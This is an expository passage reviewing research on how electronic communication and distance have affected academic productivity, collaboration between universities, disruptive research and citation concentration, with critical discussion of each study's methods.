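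It is also hard to see how better communication could make the effect negative. If people everywhere can reach the same colleagues, a post at Harvard should add nothing to a researcher's output, but it shouldn't reduce it by 1.8 pages a year. Kim and colleagues suggest that brilliant colleagues may make people too cautious. They also considered whether famous professors had stopped publishing in journals because they could post papers online, but the decline was, if anything, sharper among junior academics, who need journal articles to get tenure.

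### Who moved, and who is missing

People don't change jobs at random, and this could distort the estimates. Suppose top departments in the 1970s were good at spotting young economists who were about to do their best work. These economists' output would have risen after the move even if the new department had done nothing for them. In a comparison of output before and after moves, the only group that clearly gained by moving up was 31 assistant and associate professors in the 1970s, whose output rose by about 2 pages a year. The 28 full professors who moved up in that decade gained nothing. Upward moves therefore provide rather thin direct evidence that elite departments made economists more productive in the 1970s.

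Kim and colleagues tried to correct for this by predicting where each person would work from factors such as age and the flight time to the city where they went to college. With the correction, six economics departments had a clearly positive effect in the 1970s, seven in the 1980s and two in the 1990s. The benefit still mostly disappears by the 1990s, but most of the individual estimates are now too imprecise to support firm conclusions. The prediction also relies heavily on where a person worked the year before, which was itself the result of an earlier choice.

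Everyone in the sample held a top-25 post at some time. The data therefore exclude economists who spent their whole careers at little-known colleges, and the study can't show that they caught up. It shows that people who had been good enough for a top department, or soon would be, could work elsewhere in the 1990s without publishing less. Many of them presumably took their contacts with them. Alison Wolf, a professor at King's College London, made a similar point in *Times Higher Education* when the working paper came out in 2006. She argued that if productive authors outside the elite work almost entirely with people they met as students at elite universities, the top departments will hardly become less attractive. The former students and supervisors who kept working together over BITNET fit this pattern.

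Wolf also doubted that the result would carry over to other subjects. Economists who analyse data that someone else collected can easily work at a distance, whereas laboratory scientists need equipment and people to run it.

### Why elite departments still published more

The last row of the table shows that the gap in average output between the top 25 and other universities grew over the same years, which seems to contradict the other rows. Kim and colleagues explain that the top universities no longer made people more productive, but were attracting and keeping more productive people. In every decade, new recruits to these departments had been publishing more than the people already there, after allowing for age and rank.

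Kim and colleagues infer that productive economists join departments that do nothing for their output because they value prestige, good students and the company of other strong researchers for their own sake. They base this on the finding that average output was higher at universities with highly ranked undergraduate programmes, and in departments that had published a lot ten years earlier. A department with a great past can therefore stay on top long after it has lost its original advantage.

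It is less certain that the gap grew than that it existed. Everyone in the sample held a top-25 post at some point, so many of those working elsewhere in the 1970s had yet to join a top department. By the 1990s, more of those working elsewhere had already left one. This shift alone could have made the comparison group weaker, even if other universities had not changed relative to the elite.

### More collaboration, sorted by rank

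Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi (2008), in *Multi-University Research Teams*, looked beyond the small fields of economics and finance to collaboration in nearly all fields, using papers from 662 American universities between 1975 and 2005. They report a total of 4.2 million papers, but that includes every paper with an American address, according to their supplement, *Multi-university Research Collaborations*. About 2.7 million of these came from the 662 universities.

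The share of science and engineering papers written by collaborators at different universities quadrupled, reaching 32.8 per cent in 2005, and in the social sciences it peaked at 34.4 per cent. The share increased in 168 of the 172 science and engineering subfields. Growth in science and engineering was steady, at about 0.8 percentage points in a typical year, except for a 3.4-point jump in 1998, after which it returned to its earlier pace. Jones and colleagues conclude that most of the causes were older than the internet. One possible cause is specialisation, because as fields divide into narrower topics, a department is less likely to employ the expert a researcher needs.

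They ranked universities by the total citations to each university's papers and compared actual partnerships with random pairing. In science and engineering, the top 5 per cent of universities accounted for about 38 per cent of the university affiliations on papers from two universities. With random pairing, about 14.5 per cent of these papers (0.38 × 0.38) would have come from two top universities. The actual figure for 2001–2005 was 16.6 per cent, or 1.14 times the share expected from random pairing.

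| Partners, 2001–2005 | Science and engineering, actual papers / expected papers | Social sciences, actual papers / expected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Two universities in the top 5% | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| One in the top 5%, one in the bottom 80% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Two universities in the bottom 80% | 1.89 | 1.35 |

Jones and colleagues say that this stratification increased over time, and in the social sciences it clearly did. The ratio for pairs of top universities there rose by 0.25 from the late 1970s, when it was barely above what random pairing would produce. In science and engineering it rose by only 0.05, or 0.12 when universities are ranked by an index of highly cited papers. The ratio for pairs of top and bottom universities in those fields fell by just 0.02.

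These ratios show how partnerships were distributed, not how many there were. Because the share of papers written across universities had quadrupled, researchers in the bottom 80 per cent almost certainly wrote far more papers with elite universities in 2005 than in 1975. Access to elite collaborators widened, even though elite universities chose each other as partners slightly more often than before.

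This also helps to reconcile the study with the 61 per cent figure from economics. Minnesota and the University of California, San Diego, are just outside Kim and colleagues' top 25 but comfortably in the top 5 per cent for science and engineering in Jones and colleagues' ranking. A paper by an economist at Chicago and someone at Minnesota is a link between the elite and the non-elite by Kim and colleagues' definition, but would probably be a link within the elite by Jones and colleagues' definition.

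A paper's citations seemed to depend on which universities collaborated. In science and engineering, a team from a single university in the top 5 per cent had a 37 per cent chance of above-average citations, and a team from two such universities had a chance about 6 percentage points higher. For a team from a single university in the bottom 80 per cent, the chance was 23.5 per cent. Adding a partner from the top tenth of universities raised it by 7 points, while a lower-ranked partner raised it by only 1. Better researchers probably find better partners, so collaboration doesn't explain all of these gains, and some may come from readers' respect for famous universities.

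### Making people productive or collecting them

Studies of other fields disagree about how much a university helps its members. In *Productivity and mobility in academic research*, Dubois, Rochet and Schlenker studied mathematicians around the world from 1984 to 2006, a field that, like economics, needs little equipment. They found that the best American departments succeeded mainly by hiring the most promising people. They add in their working paper that bringing these people together did not necessarily make them better.

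*Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (2019) reached the opposite conclusion for another field. It used matched pairs of academics to separate the effect of training at a prestigious university from that of working at one, and found that where they worked, not selection, drove how much they published and how prominent they became. Chandra and Xu's *Productivity Differences in Fundamental Life-Sciences Discovery* (2024) followed life scientists who moved, much as Kim and colleagues did, and attributes 40 to 50 per cent of the differences in productivity between institutions to the institutions themselves. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, these differences were large even among the fifty most productive institutions.

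Laboratories may explain some of the disagreement, but Chandra and Xu found only a small role for research spending. Star researchers accounted for 20 to 25 per cent of the institutional effect, or roughly a tenth of the total difference between institutions. Much of what a good institution does for a life scientist remains unexplained. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the elite benefit did not disappear across science as it did in economics.

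Even before electronic communication, some scientists seem to have depended little on colleagues in their own department. *Peer Effects in Science* examines the Nazi government's dismissal of science professors, which suddenly removed good colleagues from some German departments but not others. The paper reports that the quality of the local faculty mattered a great deal for doctoral students but did not affect professors' output. The quality of a professor's co-authors did affect output, wherever the co-authors worked. These professors already had something like an invisible college, but the students did not and needed the department.

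The dismissals still harmed the departments. Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, found that when a department lost 10 per cent of its human capital this way, its productivity fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the short run. That was about four times the effect of losing 10 per cent of its physical facilities to Allied bombing, and the loss of people had lasting effects. A department can therefore be strong because of who works there, even if it does not make its established members more productive.

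If a leading university makes its members more productive, an equally able scientist elsewhere produces less, and better communication might supply some of the missing help. If it mainly recruits people who are already productive, the outsider may do just as much good work and still miss out on the other benefits of belonging to it. Kim and colleagues cite a 2006 study by the economist Oyer, who compared new economics PhDs who entered the job market in good and bad years, when luck affected who got a top post. A first job in a top department brought them lasting career benefits but did not make them more productive.

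## Does distance still decide who works together and what they discover?

Distance reduced collaboration between cities in different countries more in 2022 than in 2000, according to *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 39.35 million articles from 2000 to 2022, whose authors worked in 3,794 cities across 95 countries, and estimated how the number of joint papers between cities in different countries depends on distance. Its result for science as a whole is the opposite of what we would expect if researchers no longer needed good colleagues down the corridor, as Kim and colleagues argued for economists.

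### Collaboration and citation since 2000

Wu and colleagues used a gravity model with some extra terms. For cities i and j, the expected number of joint papers is

joint papers = k × (nᵢ × θᵢ) × (nⱼ × θⱼ) × C / distance^b

Here n is the number of papers a city publishes, and θ is its general appeal as a partner, which might come from a famous university or good equipment. C is how much the two countries' scientists tend to work together, and k and b mean the same as in the simple model.

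Averaged over fields, the exponent b rose from 0.37 in 2000 to 0.48 in 2022. Suppose two pairs of cities are alike except that one pair is ten times as far apart. In 2000 the distant pair would be expected to produce 10^−0.37, or about 43 per cent, as many joint papers as the close pair. By 2022 the expected share had fallen to 10^−0.48, or about 33 per cent. The exponent rose in most fields, and distance mattered most in the physical sciences.

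Distance reduces citations much less than it reduces co-authorship. The distance exponent for international citations never exceeded about 0.02, and it has been falling since 2001. At 0.02, a tenfold increase in distance reduces citations by about 5 per cent. Scientists evidently read and use work from far away, even though they are less likely to write papers with the people who did it.

Which country a paper comes from matters more than how far away it is. Before the adjustments for cities and countries, citations across borders fall with distance, with an exponent of about 0.45. But most countries favour their own research, and nearly all favour American research. China has become a more popular partner than the United States since about 2010, yet other countries still cite Chinese work less than the model predicts. Chinese papers also cite American papers far more than American papers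 cite Chinese ones. It seems to have become easier for Chinese scientists to find foreign co-authors, without a matching gain in recognition.

This evidence has some gaps. Wu and colleagues fitted the model only to the top 10 per cent of cities, which produce most papers but exclude the most peripheral scientists. The model also fitted poorly in the health sciences, where distance seemed to matter less over time. They did not test why b rose. They mention funding systems, administrative barriers, culture and language, but most of these obstacles already existed in 2000, so these are a better explanation of why distance matters than of why it came to matter more.

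### Why teams can spread out anyway

Scientific teams are much more spread out than they used to be. Lin, Frey and Wu calculated in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2023) that the average distance between co-authors grew from about 100 kilometres in 1960 to nearly 1,000 kilometres in 2020. The share of papers by teams more than 2,500 kilometres apart rose from 2 to 15 per cent.

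The average distance between collaborators can grow even when b rises and distance becomes a bigger handicap. Imagine a city with two foreign partners, one 1,000 kilometres away and the other 10,000, which publish equally many papers in 2000. With b at 0.37, the city might write 100 papers with the near partner and 43 with the far one, at an average distance of about 3,700 kilometres. By 2022 the far partner publishes three times as much as before, while the near one publishes the same amount. The higher b alone would have cut the 43 papers to 33, but the far partner's growth triples them to 99. The average distance is now about 5,500 kilometres.

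The growth of Chinese science is the obvious real example. A general increase in collaboration would have a similar effect, because teams once based in one city (a distance of zero) would now include someone from elsewhere.

### The pandemic

COVID-19 forced even people in the same department to work remotely. In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) tracked collaboration before, during and after the pandemic using 1.6 million preprints from arXiv, a server where mainly physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers. Preprints suit this question because they appear sooner after the work than journal articles do.

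Venturini and colleagues also fitted a gravity model for each month. The exponent on distance was fairly stable until about 2018, rose sharply until 2021 and then fell until the data end in 2023. The average distance between co-authors increased throughout, even while the exponent was rising, and grew fastest after 2021.

Venturini and colleagues attribute the fall in the exponent to the shift to remote work. This is plausible, since a collaboration that began on a video call in 2020 might well produce its first preprint in 2021 or 2022. But the exponent had started its unexplained rise two years before the pandemic, so some of the later fall could be a return to its earlier level. For the earlier period, Wu and colleagues found an increase, while Venturini and colleagues found little change. Their gravity models cover different fields, and only Wu and colleagues' model has a separate term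 for countries. It is too early to say that the pandemic changed the long-term trend.

Excluding work on COVID-19, the average number of citations a preprint received in its first year also fell after 2020, having increased until then. Venturini and colleagues suggest that research got worse because scientists had fewer spontaneous conversations. Their data can't show this, because they compare later preprints with earlier ones rather than remote teams with onsite teams in the same years. Closed laboratories, childcare or more competing papers could also have reduced citations. The data include about 147,000 preprints a year for 2021–2023, compared with about 96,000 a year for 2015–2019. The citation records end in 2024, so they may also be incomplete for the newest preprints.

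The distance between collaborators' offices is also an unreliable measure of who was working remotely in 2020. Two physicists with offices on the same corridor were both working from home, while a pair in Rome and Boston lost only their occasional visits. Lin and colleagues found that over the past half-century, papers by teams whose members were farther apart received more citations on average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that working at a distance makes papers less useful to others.

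### How the disruption score works

A highly cited paper may open a new line of research or add a useful result to an old one. The disruption score is meant to distinguish the two by checking whether later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors or along with them. Lingfei Wu, one of Lin's co-authors, told the American Physical Society that the researchers "use the citations like votes", and that citing a paper but not its predecessors counts as a vote for novelty.

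The formula is

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

where A is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite the references but not the work. Suppose that ten later papers cite a new paper or its references. Five cite only the new paper, two cite it along with a reference, and three cite only the references. Then D = (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3. If one had cited only the new paper and six had cited both, D would be −0.5.

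Lin and colleagues give Watson and Crick's paper on DNA a score of 0.96, which puts it in the top 1 per cent. The 2001 paper on the human genome, which Watson also helped write, scores −0.017. Most papers score very close to zero, so even this slightly negative score puts it in the bottom 6 per cent.

### What remote teams do

Lin and colleagues calculated the score for papers published between 1960 and 2020 and patents filed between 1976 and 2020, starting with about 20 million papers and 4 million patents. They counted a team as onsite if all its members were in the same city. For papers, the chance of a score above zero was 28 per cent for onsite teams and 22 per cent for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the figures were 67 and 55 per cent.

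Most of this gap comes from differences between the teams. Remote teams are larger, for example, and their members are further into their careers. Lin and colleagues also suggest that less disruptive scholars may end up at more marginal universities, where people have more to gain from remote collaboration. When the researchers compared the same people's work in different teams, controlling for field, period, team size and several other factors, the chance fell only from 20.4 to 19.5 per cent for papers and from 58.2 to 56.5 per cent for patents. With millions of papers, these differences are very unlikely to be random, but they are small.

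To study who does what, Lin and colleagues collected 89,575 author contribution statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. They then looked at 21,373 scientists who had worked in both kinds of team.

| Task | Share of scientists who did it in onsite teams | Share of the same scientists who did it in remote teams |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
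| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that onsite teams conceive research and remote teams carry it out. The table supports the first claim better than the second, because people in remote teams did less of every task except experiments, which barely changed. Part of the drop reflects team size, since each person in a bigger team does fewer of the tasks. After controlling for size, field and period, the same scientist was still about 5 percentage points less likely to help conceive the research in a remote team than in an onsite one.

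Distance also mattered more when co-authors differed in rank. In onsite teams, two co-authors had about a 34 per cent chance of conceiving the research together, however unequal their citation counts. In remote teams, the chance was 33 per cent for co-authors with equal counts but 23 per cent when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. Some of the unequal onsite pairs must be students and their supervisors, who would plan a project together anyway.

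The BITNET studies had no such data. Lin and colleagues' data come from later years and other fields, but they suggest that junior partners working at a distance often have little say in what the project is about. An unknown scientist in such a team probably also learns less about how an established one chooses problems.

### Did the penalty reverse?

Carl Benedikt Frey, the second author of that study, had earlier co-written *Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), which examined nearly 13 million research teams from 1961 to 2020. It also found that separated teams were less disruptive on average. But this difference had disappeared by the 2010s, and after 2015 separated teams were slightly more likely than others to produce disruptive work.

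Chen and colleagues think better tools are the reason. Email and the web had arrived by the 1990s, but Zoom, Google Drive and Slack date from 2012 or later. They found weak evidence that separation did less harm when team members were in countries with more broadband connections. They also found that after 2010, but not before, a separated team did more disruptive work if a member had moved to a higher-ranked university. In VoxEU's *Disrupting science*, a summary for general readers, they suggest that this member could now tell the rest of the team what local colleagues had said. If so, online tools have made a contact at a top university more valuable, but only to people elsewhere who have one.

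The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Lin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A team is remote if | its members are in different cities | its members are at different institutions, even in one city |
| Work is disruptive if | its score is above 0 | the team's average score for the year is in the top 10% |
| Main comparison | the same scientist in different teams | exactly the same team before and after its members separate |
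| Average penalty for papers | 0.9 percentage points | 0.6 percentage points |
| Change over time | smaller after 2000 | gone in the 2010s, reversed after 2015 |

The periods studied explain some of the difference. To test for change over time, Lin and colleagues split their data only at 2000. With all their controls, the penalty for papers was about 1.3 percentage points before that year and 0.8 afterwards. The second figure could reflect a large penalty in the 2000s and none in the 2010s, so their claim that remote teams did worse in all periods is weaker evidence against a recent reversal than it sounds. The penalty for patents, however, did not shrink.

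Chen and colleagues could follow only the 13 per cent of teams that published together in more than one year. Most of the teams whose locations changed had started at one institution and then separated, so their members had already learned to work together in person. Video calls and shared documents may keep such a team inventive, but they may not be enough for a group that has never met.

The result for the years after 2015 is the least secure. The data end in 2020, so those papers had little time to collect citations and their scores could change considerably. Chen and colleagues compare papers only with others from the same field and year, which removes the problem if it affects both kinds of team equally. But a team at three universities might, for instance, attract readers sooner. The penalty seems fairly likely to have shrunk, though we need more years of citation data to tell whether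 separated teams now have an advantage.

### Doubts about the score

Both studies depend on the disruption score, which is sensitive to the length of a paper's reference list. A team that cites 60 earlier works gives later authors three times as many chances to cite one of them as a team that cites 20, and each such citation lowers the score. If remote teams tend to write longer reference lists, they will look less disruptive even when their ideas are just as new. Neither study controls for this. Database errors can also raise the score. If a paper's reference list is missing from the database, no later citations of those references can be counted, so the paper gets a perfect score of 1 as long as it has been cited at least once.

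*Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), a follow-up to the research that first linked larger teams to lower scores, acknowledges "lively debates" about whether the score is robust enough for such comparisons. Lin and colleagues partly addressed the problem with a measure that does not use citations. They found that 0.40 per cent of papers by onsite teams introduced a new scientific concept, compared with 0.32 per cent for remote teams. This agrees with their main result, but the comparison has no controls, and adding controls removed most of the gap in disruption scores.

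Harry Collins, who had studied the laser builders in the 1970s, had a more basic objection. He told Science Media Centre Spain that he would not expect huge numbers of publications to show much, since perhaps a tenth of them at best are worthwhile. He would rather interview scientists and take part in their work. Collins still shares the conclusion, because he thinks meeting face to face is vital in science.

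### New neighbours in Paris

Publication records are also weak evidence that being close causes collaboration, because scientists partly choose where they work. Two laboratories may move into the same building because they already want to collaborate. The effect of distance is easier to isolate when someone else decides who goes where.

Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, used 39,527 publications to study what happened when moves on the Jussieu campus in Paris put two laboratories in the same building or separated them. France banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its dangers, and the campus was full of it. From 1997 to 2014, a separate public body cleared the buildings one section at a time, moving laboratories at short notice to whatever space was free. The scientists had little say in the moves.

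Laboratories that became neighbours were 3.5 times as likely to publish together, though from a very low level, since only 0.4 per cent of all pairs did so in a given year. Collaboration had not been rising before the moves, so the laboratories don't seem to have arranged to be near their favourite partners. The additional papers took at least two years to appear.

Laboratories on the campus were on average only about 170 metres apart. Researchers could have walked over or, for most of the period, sent an email, but they apparently lacked a reason to. Colocation clearly increased collaboration between laboratories that had used different keywords and cited different papers before the move. It did not clearly increase collaboration between laboratories in similar fields, which would have known of each other from conferences and journals.

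Catalini examines whether being close helps people find collaborators or makes the joint work itself easier. If it mainly made the work easier, laboratories should have collaborated less once the moves separated them. On the whole they did not, although the estimate is imprecise and some pairs in similar fields may have stopped. Clancy, in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, takes the study as evidence that closeness matters for starting relationships, and much less for keeping them. BITNET's larger effect on universities in the same city also fits this interpretation.

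Closeness also affected the work itself. New neighbours were 1.36 times as likely to produce a joint paper in the most-cited quarter, and they may also have produced more papers that hardly anyone cited. Catalini suggests that when working together is easy, people put more effort into good ideas and also try weaker ones that wouldn't have been worth a trip. Neighbours gradually came to cite the same literature, even in papers they wrote separately, while laboratories that the moves had separated came to cite more different literature. This may be the most important result for an invisible college, because it shows that location affects which ideas people know about as well as whom they write with.

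While the moves were under way, laboratories collaborated with each other on a smaller share of their campus work, because they lost more collaboration with distant laboratories than they gained with new neighbours. Sharing a building affects who works together, but it doesn't guarantee more collaboration overall.

A short meeting can sometimes be enough to lead scientists to work together. Catalini cites a 2017 experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned scientists at one university to rooms for a 90-minute session to share information. Scientists who had been in the same room were 75 per cent more likely to apply for a grant together, although they could in principle have met at any time.

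### Moving abroad and cheaper travel

An established partnership may not survive a move to another country. Wu and colleagues followed 8,179 scientists who moved between countries and compared them with similar scientists who had stayed. After the move, their collaboration with people in the old country fell sharply, while collaboration in the new country grew. The mix of countries citing their work changed much less. A separated pair in Paris could still easily meet in person, but a scientist who has moved from Canada to China can't easily meet former collaborators, and may also have lost access to the grants that paid for the earlier work.

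Travel costs give another way to test whether meeting in person matters. In *How do travel costs shape collaboration?* (2020), Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé found that cheaper travel between places led to more collaboration, according to Chen and colleagues. Email costs the same whatever the airfare, so if cheaper tickets increase collaboration, visits must provide something that messages do not. People usually plan visits, though, so cheap flights probably do more for those who already know whom they want to see.

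### Artificial intelligence research

AI researchers can share code and data online, and many of them need no laboratory, so distance might seem to matter least in their field. *Proximity Matters* (Toobaee, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2024) examined 45,738 AI publications from 2000 to 2019, by 153,720 authors in 162 countries. It used three years of publications to predict whether each pair of researchers would write a paper together in the following two years.

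Distance still made researchers less likely to work together. With other factors equal, a 10 per cent increase in the distance between two researchers reduced their chance of publishing together by 3 to 7 per cent, and being in different countries reduced it by around 30 per cent. Three-quarters of collaborations within Canada were between people less than 7 kilometres apart, although this figure is based on only 670 publications. Similar research interests predicted collaboration better than distance did.

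Shared contacts partly made up for distance. Toobaee and colleagues counted the indirect links between two researchers through people who had written papers with both. Pairs with more links were more likely to write a paper together at any distance, and the effect was stronger for researchers who were far apart. Researchers on different continents are less likely to meet at a seminar than those in the same city, so they are more likely to need somebody who knows them both.

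The size of this effect is uncertain. Toobaee and colleagues do not describe removing pairs who had already published together, and any two authors of a five-person paper automatically have three co-authors in common. Some of the apparent benefit of shared contacts may therefore come from existing teams that kept working together. The study also combines nearly two decades of data, so it doesn't show whether distance was becoming less important, and it ends before the 2020s boom in AI research.

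Even so, the pattern is close to the one Crane described in the 1970s, in which productive scientists linked groups that would otherwise have been separate. A researcher in a distant city who has published with a well-connected colleague can reach that colleague's partners. An equally able researcher there without such a colleague is disadvantaged by both distance and a lack of connections. Moving to a centre of the field, as some alignment researchers do by taking a desk in a Bay Area office, is one of the few ways to address both at once.

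## Did online contact divide science by subject instead of by place?

A university campus puts people from many subjects close together, and in Paris, laboratories gained most from becoming neighbours when they were in different fields. A scientist who can talk to anyone in the world as easily as to a neighbour may prefer to talk to people in her own specialty. In *Electronic Communities*, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997) worked out when this would balkanize a community, meaning split it into separate groups. They presented an earlier version of the model in 1996, as the web was spreading.

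### Limited attention and a choice of contacts

The model assumes that each person can keep up with at most C contacts, however many people she can reach. Price thought the same limit kept invisible colleges small. Networks had sped up information over every distance except the last 12 inches, "between the computer monitor and the brain". A person who can reach only a few others takes whoever is nearby, but she has to choose once she can reach everyone.

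Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson give each person a knowledge profile, which lists how much she can draw on in each field from her own knowledge and her contacts'. They measure how similar two people's profiles are with

similarity = (Pᵢ · Pⱼ) / (|Pᵢ| × |Pⱼ|)

The numerator multiplies the two profiles field by field and adds the results. The denominator multiplies their lengths, where a profile's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two people with the same mix of knowledge score 1, and two with no field in common score 0.

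Another measure, the index of balkanization, compares the membership of whole communities. For each pair, it squares the number of people who belong to both and divides the result by the product of the two communities' sizes. The index is 1 minus the average of these values over all pairs. For two specialties of 20 members each that share 10 people, it is 1 − 10² / (20 × 20) = 0.75. It is 1 when no communities share a member and 0 when everybody belongs to all of them.

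### Ten contacts in five fields

Suppose a geneticist has time for ten contacts and ten colleagues nearby, two in each of five fields. Counting her own knowledge as one unit of genetics, her profile is (3, 2, 2, 2, 2). A physicist in the same position has the profile (2, 3, 2, 2, 2). Multiplying the two profiles field by field and adding the results gives 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 24. The squares in each profile add up to 25, so their similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. If people spread C contacts evenly over T fields, two people from different fields have a similarity of (C² + 2C) / (C² + 2C + T), according to the proofs for Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?*, a later version of the paper.

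Once distance no longer limits contact, the geneticist fills all ten places with geneticists around the world, and the physicist does the same with physicists. Their profiles become (11, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 11, 0, 0, 0), and their similarity falls to 0, although each has as many contacts as before. A milder preference also has a large effect. If each reserves five places for their own field and spreads the other five evenly, the profiles are (7, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 7, 1, 1, 1), and the similarity is 17 / 53, or about 0.32.

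Wider access therefore makes communities overlap less if attention is limited and people want a narrower mix of contacts than they have nearby. More time for contacts doesn't necessarily increase the overlap. If the geneticist finds time for fifteen people and the five she adds are all geneticists, she still shares no contacts with the physicist.

The result reverses if researchers want variety. Suppose the geneticist's ten colleagues are all geneticists and the physicist's ten are all physicists. Their similarity starts at 0. If both want two contacts in each of the five fields, online access makes this possible, and their similarity rises to 0.96. The technology is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on how people's preferences compare with their surroundings.

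Balkanization could be efficient, since specialists may do their best work with one another, but it could also prevent useful connections between fields. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson give the example of Black and Scholes, who worked out how to price stock options and recognised their formula as the physicists' equation for heat transfer. Other people get most of the benefit from such a connection, so individuals may make too little effort to talk to other fields. This may be happening now between AI safety and AI ethics authors.

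The model shows that wider access could divide science, but not whether scientists want a narrower mix than their departments provide. That varies by scientist, and a department is already fairly specialised compared with a whole campus.

### Economists' co-authors

Rosenblat and Mobius (2004), in *Getting Closer or Drifting Apart*, tested the idea on academic economists. In their model, easier communication can make a discipline both more divided and better connected. People of two types alternate around a circle and start four projects at a time. When communication becomes easier, they replace some nearby partners of the other type with distant partners of their own. The share of contact within each type always rises, but in a large enough network, news still travels faster between two people chosen at random, because each message goes further and some contact between the types remains.

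Rosenblat and Mobius mainly used 1,772 co-authored papers, each with at least one author based in the United States, published in eight leading economics journals between 1980 and 1998. To measure how similar two co-authors were, they calculated the share of each author's earlier papers in each of 17 fields, then added up the smaller of the two shares in every field to get the pair's overlap. An economist who divides her papers equally between labour and public finance has an overlap of 0.5 with one who writes only about labour. They called a pair similar if its overlap was above the median.

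Among pairs based in the United States, they estimated that a possible project with a partner more than 200 kilometres away was about 30 per cent more likely to go ahead in the 1990s than in the 1980s, relative to one with a nearby partner. A project with a dissimilar partner became about 20 per cent less likely to go ahead. Both changes match the model's predictions.

The evidence for the second change is weaker. The change is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it loses even that significance after controlling for how much each author had published. The evidence is stronger when the data include papers with a co-author abroad, but Rosenblat and Mobius found no clear increase in the preference for foreign partners. That finding fits poorly with the theory, in which people become choosier because distant partners have become easier to reach.

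Rosenblat and Mobius also could not observe projects that never became papers. They had to assume that the pool of possible partners, meaning who worked where and on what, stayed much the same between the two decades. Comparing decades can't separate the effect of email from the effects of cheaper flights and telephone calls, which they also mention.

Economists' co-authorship network became more closely connected. The average chain of co-authors between two economists shortened from 8.57 links in the twenty years before 1989 to 7.98 in the twenty years before 1999, after an adjustment for the general growth of co-authorship. But this average covers only the main connected network, about 3,400 of the roughly 8,800 authors in the data. It omits economists who wrote alone or only within a small separate group, including many of the people an invisible college leaves out.

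### Did online journals narrow what scientists cite?

Scientists also learn about one another's work by reading, and online journals let them read far more of it. The sociologist James Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, argued that they ended up citing less of it. He matched a database of 34 million articles and their citations from 1945 to 2005 to records of which journals were online between 1998 and 2005. He then compared each journal and subfield with itself over time, as more of its back issues became available online.

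Greater online access was associated with citations to fewer and newer works. In Evans's model, five more years of free and commercial online availability would reduce the number of a typical journal's articles cited at least once in a year from 600 to 200. For a typical subfield, the number would fall from 25,000 to 15,000. Fifteen more years online would reduce the average age of cited work from 5.6 years to less than 4.5.

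He also measured concentration with a Herfindahl index, the sum of each article's squared share of the citations, which equals 1 when a single article gets them all. Ten more years of commercial availability raised the index within a journal from 0.088 to 0.105. Free availability slightly reduced it within journals but raised it within subfields.

Evans suggested that readers of printed volumes come across articles they weren't looking for. Online readers search for a topic and follow links to articles others have cited, so they quickly reach the prevailing opinion. He wrote that "poor indexing" was one of print's main advantages. If he is right, scientists who never meet can converge on the same few papers.

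The drop from 600 to 200 comes from Evans's estimate of how many more different articles scientists would have cited without online access. The actual number rose every year. The science writer Philip Ball (2008) noted in *Who says the Internet broadens your horizons?* that a journal need not lose citations overall when it goes online, since the same citations may go to fewer of its articles. The average article was in a journal with less than two years of issues online, so estimates for five, ten or fifteen more years go far beyond the typical case. Evans also allowed only for a steady trend over time. If citation habits changed unevenly around 2000 for other reasons, the change could appear in his results as an effect of online access.

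Even if the estimate is correct, it does not prove that narrowing is bad. Stevan Harnad, an advocate of free access to research, replied to Evans that researchers had previously cited what their libraries could afford, and could now pick the best. Carol Tenopir, who surveyed what researchers read, disputed the narrowing itself. "Electronic journals, I can say with confidence, have broadened reading," she said in a *Boston Globe* article quoted by The Society Pages. But people can read more widely and still cite the same famous papers.

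### Why the trends point in opposite directions

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, looked at citations to about 27 million papers and found that they had spread across a larger share of papers. In medicine, 24 per cent of the papers published in 1990 received 80 per cent of the citations in the next two years, compared with 33 per cent of those published in 2005. The share rose from 23 to 28 per cent in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 19 to 28 per cent in the social sciences. Only the humanities showed no trend.

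Part of the conflict comes from how researchers treat papers that nobody cites. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, compared methods on the same journals from 1980 to 2020. The Gini coefficient rose by 4 to 7 per cent when they started from reference lists, as Evans did, and left out uncited papers, but fell by 5 to 8 per cent when they included uncited papers.

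For instance, suppose the two uncited papers in the earlier five-paper Gini example each receive one citation and nothing else changes.

| | Citations | Gini, all five papers | Gini, cited papers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0, 0, 1, 4, 15 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| After | 1, 1, 1, 4, 15 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Citations are now more equal among all five papers, but the cited group looks more unequal because two papers with one citation each have joined it. Similarly, in science as a whole, the share of articles with no citations from other authors within ten years fell from 34 per cent for those published in 1980 to 11 per cent for those published in 2010.

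This doesn't explain everything, because Larivière and colleagues also found a decline with the Herfindahl index, which gives uncited papers no weight. But that index falls almost automatically as the literature grows. It is 0.01 for 100 equally cited papers and 0.005 for 200.

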